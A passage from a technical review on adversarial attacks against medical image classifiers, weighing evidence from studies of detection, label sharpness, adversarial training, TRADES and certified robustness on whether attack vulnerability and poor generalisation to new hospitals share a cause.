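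The true gap could be larger for two reasons. Ma and colleagues scaled their images to run from −1 to 1, and if they set their budgets on that scale, 1/255 is only half a grey level. They also found that networks with more classes were generally easier to attack. At 0.3/255, PGD reduced accuracy on chest X-rays to 0.56% with two classes, 0.30% with three and 0.08% with four. The ImageNet networks were more robust even though their 1,000 classes should have made them easier to attack.

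The more serious weakness is that the chest network, with an AUC of 0.61, barely generalised to new scans from its own source, so it can't show how fragile a useful chest X-ray network would be. Finlayson's pneumothorax network had an AUC of 0.937, and its accuracy also fell to 0% under attack. Good generalisation evidently did not protect that network, but because both networks scored 0%, the comparison can't show whether it helped a little.

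The claim that medical networks are more fragile than networks for natural images remains common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes them as substantially less stable and cites accuracies under attack of 25.6% for CT scans and 23.9% for mammograms as evidence. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, report the same two figures for PGD with a budget of 0.004, or about one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The figures show that these medical networks are vulnerable, but not that they are more vulnerable than networks for natural images.

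The accuracies under attack also understate the damage. Before the attack, Joel's networks were 75.4% and 76.4% accurate, so they misclassified 24.6% and 23.6% of images, which almost matches their accuracies under attack. The attack probably reversed nearly every answer, turning their original mistakes into correct answers. If those mistakes still count as errors, robust accuracy was probably close to zero.

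### Texture and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues give texture as one of two reasons why medical networks might be easier to fool. They mapped how strongly each pixel affected the loss for a few images, and some medical images had much larger sensitive areas than the photographs did. They suggest that rich biological texture draws the network's attention to regions unrelated to the diagnosis, giving an attacker more pixels to exploit. They call this only a partial answer because photographs can have complex textures too.

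They think the more important reason is that networks designed for ImageNet are too large for medical tasks. In a middle layer of ResNet-50, medical images produced much simpler patterns than photographs, which they take as a sign that a smaller network would be enough. They then altered each image in two directions at once, one taken from the network's own gradient and the other from the gradients of separately trained networks. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images but stayed fairly flat around the photographs.

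A steep loss means little more than that small changes to the pixels do a lot of harm, so it doesn't really explain the vulnerability. The flat loss around photographs is also puzzling, because Ma's plots extend to 8/255 in each direction, yet Shafahi's ImageNet network had almost no accuracy left at 2/255. The photographs in the plots may have been unusually robust, or the two straight directions may not have included the changes that PGD finds.

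Testing the size explanation requires networks of different sizes trained on the same images. Ma and colleagues used only ResNet-50, and Rodriguez's medical ResNets showed no consistent trend in robustness between 20 and 50 layers. The texture explanation has slightly better support, but the evidence comes from only a handful of images.

### Why attacked scans are easy to detect

The attacks fooled Ma's networks easily, but simple programs could usually detect them. Ma and colleagues attacked the images that each network had classified correctly and recorded the network's deep features, the 128 numbers it computes just before its final answer. They then trained a random forest, a standard classifier, to separate the features of attacked images from those of unaltered ones. When tested on further images, its AUC was above 0.98 for all four attacks on all three datasets.

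A second detector measured how densely the training images of a class cluster around a new image in the network's output space. Its AUC was above 0.99 in every test. Two other detectors were less reliable, and one had an AUC of 0.65 for FGSM attacks on skin images. Detectors trained on one attack, either FGSM or PGD, had an AUC of 1.00 against the other three attacks.

Near-perfect detection suggests that the attacks push scans off the data manifold, to where real scans rarely fall, because an on-manifold adversarial example should be hard for a detector to distinguish from an ordinary held-out scan. This fits Stutz's view that ordinary attacks exploit something other than the errors a network makes on new images from the same source.

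However, the detectors examined the network's response, not the image. An attack that keeps raising the loss drives the network's scores to extremes, which could look abnormal even if the image did not.

The chest X-ray result may have an even simpler explanation. Ma's chest network probably classified almost every scan as healthy, so most of the scans it classified correctly were healthy, and a successful attack changed their classification to pneumothorax. If 980 of 1,000 correctly classified scans were healthy, a detector that flagged every scan classified as pneumothorax would catch 980 of the 1,000 attacked scans and wrongly flag only 20 of the unaltered ones. Its AUC would be 0.98, even though it used no information about the data manifold.

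Joel and colleagues provide better evidence, because two of their detectors worked directly on the images. They used classifiers for detecting cancer in CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. At a perturbation budget of 0.004, a ResNet detector distinguished attacked from unaltered images with 100% accuracy for CT and mammography and 90.0% for MRI. The attack must therefore leave a trace in the pixels, even if a radiologist can't see it. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect, and the size of the perturbations used to train the detector strongly affected which ones it could detect.

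Being able to detect attacks doesn't settle whether poor generalisation and adversarial vulnerability are separate failures. Both studies tested their detectors on attacked and unaltered images from the same collections. A scan from an unfamiliar machine might also trigger the detectors, in which case both failures would involve inputs that leave the manifold. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) describes later attacks built to evade such detectors, so not all adversarial examples are easy to detect.

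### Label sharpness and intrinsic dimension

Ma's explanations concern how a network responds to medical images. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, look instead for a property that researchers can measure before training any network. They call it label sharpness, and define it as the largest difference in label per unit of distance between two images:

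K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

The labels are 0 and 1, and the distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences). Pairs with the same label contribute zero, so K is 1 divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels. If the closest healthy and diseased scans are 40 units apart, K is 0.025. Konz and Mazurowski estimate K from 1,000 randomly chosen images, half from each class.

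They also use a dataset's intrinsic dimension, d, which is the dimension of the data manifold, or roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. It is far smaller than the number of pixels. They estimate it from how quickly the number of neighbours around an image grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about four if d is 2, and by about a million if d is 20.

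The theory has two scaling laws, where N is the number of training images:

test loss ∝ K · N^(−1/d)

lower bound on robustness radius ∝ 1/K

The robustness radius is the size of the smallest change to an image that makes the network give a wrong answer. The first law assumes that the network fits all its training images perfectly. A new scan lies some distance from the nearest training scan, and K limits how much the correct label can change over that distance. As the number of training images, N, grows, the typical distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). The network's output might change faster than the label does, but Konz and Mazurowski prove that, between real images, its steepest rate of change approaches K as the training set grows.

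The second law uses the same rate. If the output can change by at most K per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the image a certain distance before the answer changes. N doesn't appear in this law because bringing the training images closer together doesn't change that distance.

Suppose d is 20 and one dataset's K is 2.5 times another's, roughly the gap that Konz and Mazurowski measured between medical and natural images. The table sets both quantities to 1 for the dataset with the lower K.

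| Dataset | Test loss | Guaranteed robustness radius |
|---|---|---|
| Lower K | 1 | 1 |
| K 2.5 times higher | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| K 2.5 times higher, 100 times the data | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| K 2.5 times higher, 91 million times the data | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The figure of 91 million is 2.5 to the power of 20. Enough extra data would offset the effect of sharper labels on test loss, though no hospital could collect that much. It would not change the guaranteed radius. If the theory is right, label sharpness is a cause of both failures, while the amount of data affects only generalisation. Both laws apply to test images from the same source as the training images, so neither predicts how a network will perform at a new hospital.

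Konz and Mazurowski's own results suggest that the first law is incomplete. CIFAR-10 photographs and CheXpert X-rays had similar intrinsic dimensions, between about 15 and 17, so under the law, increasing the training set from 1,000 images to 9,250 should reduce the loss by about 13% on both. Across the six networks, it fell by 69% to 89% on CIFAR-10 and by 10% to 43% on CheXpert. The law only sets an upper limit on the loss, so a faster fall doesn't contradict it. But K is fixed for each dataset, so it can't explain why the gap between the two widened with more data.

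### The evidence from eleven datasets

To test the theory, Konz and Mazurowski used seven radiology datasets and four natural ones. The medical tasks were to detect brain tumours, breast cancer and higher-risk prostate cancer on MRI; bleeding on brain CT; and fluid around the lungs, bone and joint abnormalities, and knee arthritis on X-rays. The natural datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The researchers trained three ResNets and three VGG networks, an older design, on 500 to 1,750 images from each dataset and tested them on 750 others.

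K was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the medical datasets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the natural ones. The medical networks usually had a higher test loss than natural-image networks trained on datasets of the same size and similar intrinsic dimension. Adding K to the first law improved its fit for all six networks. This is limited evidence that K itself matters, because K mainly separates the medical datasets from the natural ones, and any other difference between the two groups could also have improved the fit.

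They measured robustness by how much the loss rose under FGSM attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They calculated the correlation between that rise and K for each network. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations among the six networks.

| Datasets | Budget 1/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.47 to 0.77 | 0.18 to 0.58 |
| Seven medical | 0.26 to 0.69 | −0.23 to 0.66 |
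| Four natural | −0.39 to −0.24 | −0.66 to −0.43 |

Every correlation was positive across all the datasets together, as the theory predicts, but negative within the natural datasets, where attacks did less harm when the labels were sharper. Much of the overall correlation must therefore come from the difference between the medical and natural groups. The correlations within the medical group fit the theory better, especially for the VGG networks, where they stayed between 0.49 and 0.71 at every budget.

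These results are all uncertain because there are so few datasets. Across all eleven, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only eight of the 24 overall correlations do. For the seven medical datasets the threshold is about 0.75, which none of the correlations reaches. With only four natural image datasets, a negative correlation could easily arise by chance.

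FGSM is also too weak an attack to be a good test of a theory about the smallest harmful change. Ma's skin network kept 30.0% accuracy under FGSM, while the other two kept less than 2%. A low K might explain the difference, since Konz and Mazurowski measured K at about 1 × 10⁻⁴ for a related collection of skin images, lower than for any of their radiology datasets. But the skin network's advantage almost disappeared under PGD.

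The experiment also doesn't test the most useful prediction, which is that adding training images should not make a network more robust if the second law is right. Konz and Mazurowski averaged their attack results over the different training set sizes because size plays no role in the theory, so the reported correlations can't show whether training set size affects robustness.

Another difficulty is that a single pair of images determines K. In the brain tumour and breast cancer datasets, the images are slices from three-dimensional scans, and a slice counts as healthy if it is at least five slices away from any slice with a tumour. Two slices from the same patient can therefore have different labels while sharing most of their anatomy, which has no counterpart in CIFAR-10. This similarity may be a real difficulty of the task, but it also depends on how the researchers chose the slices.

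K also depends on the labels, though, not just on how alike the images are. For one brain CT collection, K was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ when the task was to detect any kind of bleeding and 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ when it was to detect only epidural bleeding. All six networks were more accurate on the epidural task, as the lower K would suggest. Konz and Mazurowski's figures show that test loss was higher on that task for two networks, rising from 0.50 to 0.62 and from 0.51 to 0.90, although they write that it was lower for all six.

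### Pixel scale and the missing step

The reported values of K can't be right for the stated pixel scale. The paper describes images of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The greatest possible distance between two such greyscale images is 224, when one is entirely black and the other entirely white, so K can't be lower than 1/224, or about 0.0045. This is 18 times the typical medical value. Using three colour channels lowers the limit only to about 0.0026.

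The likely reason is that the published figures use pixel values from 0 to 255. The example in Konz and Mazurowski's released code measures K for two CIFAR-10 classes at the original size of 32 × 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and gives 0.106. Enlarging the images to 224 × 224 would multiply distances by about 7, and using values from 0 to 255 would multiply them by 255. K would then fall to about 6 × 10⁻⁵, close to the published value for natural images. If every dataset used the same scale, the choice of scale does not affect the ratio of 2.5 or the correlations.

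The scale does affect how much protection the second law implies. On the 0 to 255 scale, a K of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ means the closest healthy and diseased scans are 4,000 units apart. If a network's output changes no faster than K and the network is fully confident in the right answer, an attacker has to move the scan at least half that distance, or 2,000 units, to change its answer. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 greyscale scan, that is about 9 grey levels per pixel, whereas Ma's networks failed almost completely at one grey level per pixel.

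The discrepancy comes from a gap in the proof. Konz and Mazurowski show that the network's rate of change approaches K between real images, and they state in a footnote that their smoothness assumptions do not cover attacked ones. Their robustness law then applies the same rate in every direction, including those that lead off the manifold. A network's output can change gradually from one real scan to another and still change steeply when someone adds a faint pattern that no scanner would produce. Label sharpness may well help explain why medical networks make more mistakes on real scans, but it can't explain failures at one grey level unless it also makes the network steeper off the manifold, which the theory gives no reason to expect.

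## Experiments that change which features a network learns

Training experiments test whether poor generalisation and adversarial vulnerability are the same failure, and they do so more directly than comparisons of finished networks or datasets. Researchers keep the images and the network design fixed, change the training so that the network relies on different features, and measure its robustness and its accuracy on other images. If the two failures are the same, a network that learns to resist attack should also do better on scans from new hospitals.

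### Adversarial training and TRADES

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training adjusts them to reduce the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

minimise E [ max L(h(x + δ), y) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

In each round of training, PGD searches for the most harmful change to each image in a small batch, and the training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The attack has to start again every round because the weights have changed. With ten PGD steps, this takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Mouton and colleagues. Relying on a feature that the attack can reverse now increases the loss, so the weight updates tend to reduce the network's reliance on it.

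The usual cost is some accuracy on unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues, who split error under attack into natural error and boundary error, designed a version called TRADES with one term for each:

L(h(x), y) + β · max KL( h(x) ‖ h(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. This term does not depend on the correct label. It penalises any change in the network's output, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. A larger β puts more weight on stability.

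Suppose β is 5, and a network gives the correct class of a two-class scan a probability of 0.9, which an attack reduces to 0.3. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.79, so the total is about 4.1. A second network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 with or without the attack. Its ordinary loss is higher, at 0.36, but its divergence is zero, so the total is also 0.36. The second network therefore has the lower TRADES loss, even though it gives the correct class a lower probability on the unaltered scan.

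### Training on nonrobust features alone

Adversarial training discourages nonrobust features, the patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues also did the opposite, and trained networks for which nonrobust features were the only useful guide to the label. Their method works by relabelling attacked images:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
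2. Take a training image, such as a photograph of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
3. Use PGD to alter the image slightly until the network classifies it as a cat.
4. Label the altered image "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
5. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network from scratch on the result.
6. Test the new network on the original test images, with their correct labels.

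The dog's shape no longer matches the label, but the faint pattern that PGD added does. If that pattern were only a quirk of the first network, the second network would learn nothing that helped it classify real photographs.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network reached 95.3% accuracy. A network trained on the relabelled images reached 63.3% when the new labels were random, far above the 10% expected by chance. With fixed labels, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible shapes would do worse than chance on the real test set, yet accuracy was 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

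These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial vulnerability is just overfitting, because the patterns that PGD exploited also helped to classify new images from the same source.

Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove nonrobust features from the images. They started with random photographs and altered each one until an adversarially trained network's internal features matched those of a particular training image. They gave the new image that training image's label. A network trained on these new images was partly robust, even though its training included no attacks.

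*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* replicated the experiment and found only partial robustness. Under perturbations of up to three grey levels, the network trained on the supposedly robust images kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At eight grey levels, the network trained on those images kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. The paper attributes the gap to nonrobust features that the network learned again from the supposedly robust images.

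### Leaks and bugs

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured a flaw in the relabelling experiment with random targets. Random labels make the robust features uninformative at first, but an attack towards "cat" may also make the image very slightly more cat-like in ways that a robust network would use, and a new network could learn from that change. Goh trained a linear classifier on robust features alone and reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. With fixed targets, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is below chance.

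Goh compares the 23.5% with a full accuracy of 88%, but the 88% appears to be the ImageNet figure. Ilyas and colleagues list 63.3% for CIFAR-10, which would mean that leakage accounts for about a quarter of the improvement over chance. This is a minimum, because a deeper network might extract more. The fixed-target result is therefore the better evidence that nonrobust features are useful.

Some adversarial examples carry no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered PGD so that it fooled one network but not ten similar ones. The resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas images from ordinary PGD fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the altered PGD images, accuracy on the real test set was 2.5%, compared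 with 23.7% for ordinary PGD.

Nakkiran also showed how overfitting can create this kind of vulnerability. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand very large perturbations. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the training data, but once it had memorised almost all of its 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones, a perturbation of roughly one grey level changed its classification of nearly every test image.

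Medical datasets contain doubtful labels too. Han and colleagues, for instance, counted uncertain findings in CheXpert as present for every condition but one. If their networks memorised wrong labels, that memorisation could cause both poor generalisation and adversarial vulnerability, though nobody has shown that this happens with X-rays.

Attacks on ordinary networks probably exploit a mixture of features and bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates the mixture by running each attacked image through four more copies of the network, trained from different seeds. If the copies' average output changes by less than a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes, the attack probably exploited a bug in the original network. On CIFAR-10, this was true of 39.6% of successful attacks at three grey levels but only 0.2% at eight. Medical networks often fail at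 one or two grey levels, where bugs may be common.

Another objection comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which found that nonrobust features lost most of their usefulness in networks that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. The paper calls these features shortcuts that suit one way of training. A feature's usefulness therefore depends on the training method as well as on the images. This doesn't undo the relabelling result, since most medical classifiers train on labels.

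### The relabelling experiment on medical images

Mouton and colleagues applied both kinds of experiment to medical imaging in April 2026. They used five MedMNIST datasets: bowel tissue (PathMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), abdominal CT slices (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). Every network was a WRN-16-8, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers. The researchers avoided pretrained weights because these would have brought in features learned from other images. They also tried many training settings for each network, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

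To isolate nonrobust features, they attacked the training images that an ordinary network had classified correctly, using 100 steps of PGD, a budget of four grey levels and random targets. They then trained a new network on the relabelled images. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 59.2% on PathMNIST, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%. It was also well above chance on the other three datasets.

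Goh's objection applies here because the targets were random. If leakage were as large as Goh's minimum for CIFAR-10, about three-quarters of the improvement over chance on PathMNIST would remain. Leakage may be larger or smaller in medical images than in photographs, and a version of the experiment with fixed targets would have settled whether it explains the improvement.

In the opposite experiment, Mouton and colleagues trained networks with TRADES, using ten-step PGD, a β of 5 and the same budget. They tested all the networks on MedMNIST-C, which applies noise, blur, contrast changes, compression and other corruptions to the test images. The table shows the two datasets with the largest reported changes.

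| Training and test images | PathMNIST | OctMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 11% | 25% |
| Ordinary training, clean | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| Ordinary training, corrupted | 24.9% | 27.7% |
| TRADES, clean | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| TRADES, corrupted | 45.8% | 60.9% |
| TRADES, AutoAttack | 57.5% | 59.0% |

Training with TRADES lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets, but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on four of them. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of normally trained networks to almost 0%, so the same change in training improved resistance to both attacks and corruption. This is the best medical evidence that the two weaknesses share a cause.

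Mouton and colleagues identify that cause as nonrobust features, which improve accuracy on held-out images but reduce it on corrupted ones. Corruption generally reduced the accuracy of networks trained only on nonrobust features about as sharply as it did for ordinary networks, which supports this reading. But adversarial training also exposes a network to altered images, and some of the benefit may come from that variety. The researchers didn't train any networks on corrupted images. Doing so might have closed much of the gap without making the networks more resistant to attack.

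On PneumoniaMNIST, unlike the other datasets, TRADES did not give the best accuracy on corrupted X-rays, and the network trained only on nonrobust features still did well on them. This can happen because a feature is nonrobust if an attacker who chooses each pixel's change can reverse it, but blur or noise may leave the same feature readable. Vulnerability to attack and vulnerability to corruption therefore overlap only when the corruption damages the features that an attacker would target.

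On PathMNIST, the difference went the other way, with the TRADES network more accurate under AutoAttack than on corrupted images. AutoAttack searches for the worst case only among changes of up to four grey levels, and many corruptions change an image far more than that.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the experiment. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, the networks all had the same architecture, and the shifts were artificial corruptions, not scans from new hospitals. Doubling the attack budget to eight grey levels left the main pattern on held-out images unchanged.

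### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked X-rays

Several years earlier, Han and colleagues had tested adversarial training on X-rays from a different hospital. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 frontal chest X-rays from CheXpert, using a perturbation budget of about 1.3 grey levels for adversarial training, and tested them on 22,433 X-rays from the NIH collection. The adversarially trained network resisted attack much better than the ordinary one, but it detected disease less well on the NIH X-rays. If adversarial vulnerability and poor generalisation were the same failure, adversarial training should have improved detection on those X-rays too.

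The researchers suspected that batch normalisation, which most convolutional networks use to keep training stable, caused part of the problem. It rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance. During training, these come from the current batch of images, and the network saves running averages of them to use after training. Attacked images produce different means and variances from clean ones, so one set of averages may suit neither.

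Han and colleagues gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images. Both kinds of image shared all the remaining weights. On the NIH scans, this network nearly matched the ordinary one but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

On the CheXpert test set, the researchers found no significant difference between this network and the ordinary one. This is weak evidence that the two performed equally, because the test set had only 202 scans and the study required p < 0.001 for significance. The NIH set is a better test because it has 22,433 scans.

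The amount of training data also mattered. Ordinary adversarial training clearly reduced the AUC on two smaller datasets (knee MRI slices and lung CT images) and reduced it less on the full CheXpert set. With separate normalisation, performance on most conditions kept rising as the training set grew from 1% to 10% to 100% of CheXpert. Pneumonia was again an exception, perhaps because only 2.4% of the scans showed it.

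### Does the network need to know which images were attacked?

A network with two sets of normalisation layers is effectively two networks that share most of their weights. During training, one set handles clean images and the other handles attacked ones, which is possible because the training program generates the attacks itself. Hospital staff don't know whether an incoming scan has been attacked, so they don't know which set to use. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), which introduced separate normalisation for adversarial training, acknowledged this problem.

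Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, say that the network is accurate but less robust when every image goes through the layers for clean images, and robust but less accurate when every image goes through the layers for attacked images.

Han's own analysis also suggests this. The researchers compared how similar each network's layers were to one another, as a rough guide to how it processed an image. The pattern resembled that of an ordinary network when Han's network used its layers for clean images, and that of a network trained adversarially in the usual way when it used its layers for attacked images. The near-equal external AUC and the resistance to attack therefore probably belong to different settings of the network, and the study doesn't establish that any single setting has both.

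A hospital could use a detector to choose the setting for each scan. An attacker would then need a perturbation that fooled both the detector and the layers used for clean images. The study didn't test such an attack.

In pathology, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that separate normalisation gave no more protection than ordinary adversarial training, and warn that both defences require precise knowledge of the attack. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) keeps separate layers for clean and attacked images during training, but afterwards sends every image through the layers for attacked images, which avoids having to choose between them. A hospital could test such a network because its clean and robust accuracy come from the same configuration.

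The explanation based on mismatched averages may also be incomplete. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024), a network with separate layers had 61.8% accuracy on clean images and 22.5% under AutoAttack when all images used the layers for attacked images. Swapping the layers during training, so that attacked images used the averages from clean ones, hardly changed the results (59.6% and 22.4%).

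Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation. On ImageNet, it had 74.1% clean accuracy and 23.6% accuracy under PGD at eight grey levels, compared with 59.3% and 13.6% for adversarial training with normal batch normalisation. Removing the normalisation layers reduced the drop in clean accuracy from 16.8 points to 2.0, so most of the original drop did not come from giving up useful nonrobust features. Mouton's TRADES networks may have lost some of their accuracy for a similar reason. If so, medical networks need those features less than the drop in accuracy suggests.

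In Han's study, six radiologists also rated the networks' saliency maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). For X-rays, the average was 0.57 for the ordinary network, 2.20 after adversarial training and 2.69 with separate normalisation. Adversarial training evidently changed what the network responded to, and the radiologists preferred the resulting maps. But the network's external AUC still fell, so more plausible maps don't guarantee better performance at another hospital.

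### Tissue images from an unseen hospital

Pathology gives a clearer test, because two studies report robustness and external performance for the same networks. In Ghaffari Laleh's study, adversarial training made ResNet-50 much more robust but did not improve its performance on slides from outside hospitals. Without an attack, its AUC on those slides fell from 0.960 to 0.954 for kidney cancer and from 0.782 to 0.754 for stomach cancer. Under the strongest of the three main attacks, its AUC rose from 0.429 to 0.932 for kidney cancer and from 0.000 to 0.595 for stomach cancer.

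Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, compared networks on images from familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect tumours in CAMELYON17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images from five hospitals, using four hospitals for training and the fifth for testing. They attacked the networks using AutoAttack with a budget of two grey levels.

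| Training | Familiar hospitals, clean | Familiar hospitals, attacked | New hospital, clean | New hospital, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.4% | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial, with clean images | 95.3% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.0% |
| TRADES | 93.6% | 85.9% | 90.5% | 67.6% |

Robust accuracy at the new hospital rose from almost nothing to more than 60%, while clean accuracy there fell by two or three points. That fall is about as large as the variation between training runs, so clean accuracy may not have changed, but it clearly didn't rise along with robustness. The ordinary network's clean accuracy was 3.9 points lower at the new hospital than at the original one, and the two robust networks' clean accuracy was 3.9 and 3.1 points lower.

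The two problems were related, however. For the network trained on clean and attacked images, boundary error (the share of images it classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it) was 12.0% at the familiar hospitals and 30.4% at the new one. For TRADES, it rose from 7.7% to 22.9%. Many of the new hospital's images were apparently classified correctly but lay closer to the decision boundary than images from the familiar hospitals, a difference that clean accuracy doesn't measure.

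### Certified robustness at the new hospital

Alhamoud and colleagues also measured certified robustness, which is a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. They used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and averages the results. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, the answer cannot change within a radius of

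R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and R is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, R is about 0.32. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 greyscale scan with values from 0 to 1, shifts each pixel by about a third of a grey level. If p is 0.99, R rises to 0.58. The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not to the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from 100,000 noisy copies.

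Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation within a given radius will change the label. It fell noticeably at the new hospital, and the researchers describe the drop as four times the drop on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average certified radius on PACS fell by only about 6%. A classifier can still label an image correctly at a new hospital while p drops from 0.99 to 0.9, which shrinks its certified radius by almost half. This fits the rise in boundary error under attack.

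The clean results were less favourable outside medicine, where accuracy fell on all four benchmarks. On PACS, accuracy on an unseen style of image was 80.2% with ordinary training, 75.3% with adversarial training and 72.3% with TRADES. The largest loss was on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar camera locations, where accuracy dropped from 44.1% to 27.5% with adversarial training and 25.3% with TRADES. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that the tissue images fared better because the differences between hospitals resemble small pixel changes. They didn't test this, and the ordinarily trained network had lost so little accuracy at the new hospital that there was little room for improvement.

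### Contrast changes in X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound

Resisting an attack can also require different training from handling a shift. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, compared seven training methods on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. They simulated a shift by raising the contrast. For ultrasound, they also tested lower contrast, which might occur if the operator presses the probe too hard.

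On the X-rays and ultrasound, adversarial training alone left the network sensitive to the contrast shift. Training on images with altered contrast dealt with the shift much better, but gave less protection against attacks. The researchers' own method combines the two:

L(h(x + δ), y) + λ · JSD( h(x), h(a(x)), h(x + δ) )

Here a(x) is the image with altered contrast, JSD (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the three predictions differ, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The first term trains the network to classify attacked images correctly, and the second trains it to make the same prediction for all three versions.

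On X-rays and mammograms, the combined method was among the better ones on both tests, but on X-rays adversarial training alone was 3 to 5 points more accurate under the stronger attacks. On ultrasound, the combined method lowered clean accuracy somewhat, and two simpler methods that also trained on altered contrast handled the shift better. Each problem needed its own training, which suggests that the weaknesses are largely distinct, at least for contrast.

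The mammogram results are harder to interpret. Adversarial training alone improved robust accuracy by 5 points or less at most of the budgets tested, and the ordinary network was already fairly robust. The researchers suggest that high-resolution images (1024 × 1024 pixels) are harder to attack. That would be surprising, since more pixels normally give an attacker more small changes to combine. The training budget was also only 0.15, while the test budgets were 5 and above.

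All the shifts in this study were simulated, and the methods that handled them used the same kind of contrast change in training. The study therefore doesn't show that any of the methods would help at a new hospital.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar division for photographs. Adversarial training is not the best way to prepare a network for drawings and sketches of familiar objects. DeepAugment, which trains a network on images distorted by another network, works well on artistic versions of objects but gives little protection against attacks.

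### Why corruption and hospital results may differ

Adversarial training gave large gains on Mouton's corrupted images, but there were no gains on scans from new hospitals in the studies by Han, Ghaffari Laleh and Alhamoud. No study tested the same networks on both kinds of image, so differences in disease, image size or attack budget could explain the contrast. There are also good reasons to expect the two results to differ.

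One reason is the severity of the shift. Corruption lowered the accuracy of Mouton's ordinary networks by 64 points on PathMNIST and 55 on OctMNIST, leaving plenty of room for improvement. The new hospital in CAMELYON17 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 4 points. Adversarial training reduces accuracy on good images and increases it on badly degraded ones, so its net effect depends on how many images are degraded. With the accuracies that Mouton and colleagues report, TRADES would raise overall accuracy only if more than 37% of images on PathMNIST, or 24% on OctMNIST, were as corrupted as the benchmark's. Most scans from a competent hospital are not damaged in this way.

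Image size may matter too. Shrinking a 224 × 224 scan to 32 × 32 merges each block of 49 pixels into one, which removes much of the fine grain left by a particular scanner. If networks rely on that grain at full resolution, adversarial training might help at new hospitals, but Mouton could not have detected this with such small images. Han found no sign of such a benefit in 256 × 256 X-rays, but used an attack budget only about a third of Mouton's.

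The most important difference is probably which features each shift affects. Noise and blur damage fine detail, which adversarial training teaches a network to depend on less. A new hospital may leave fine detail intact but change something broader, such as the patients' position, the overall brightness or the proportion who are ill. Changing the contrast is an artificial example of the same problem. Doubling it around mid-grey moves a pixel from level 64 to black, a change 16 times the size of Mouton's attack budget.

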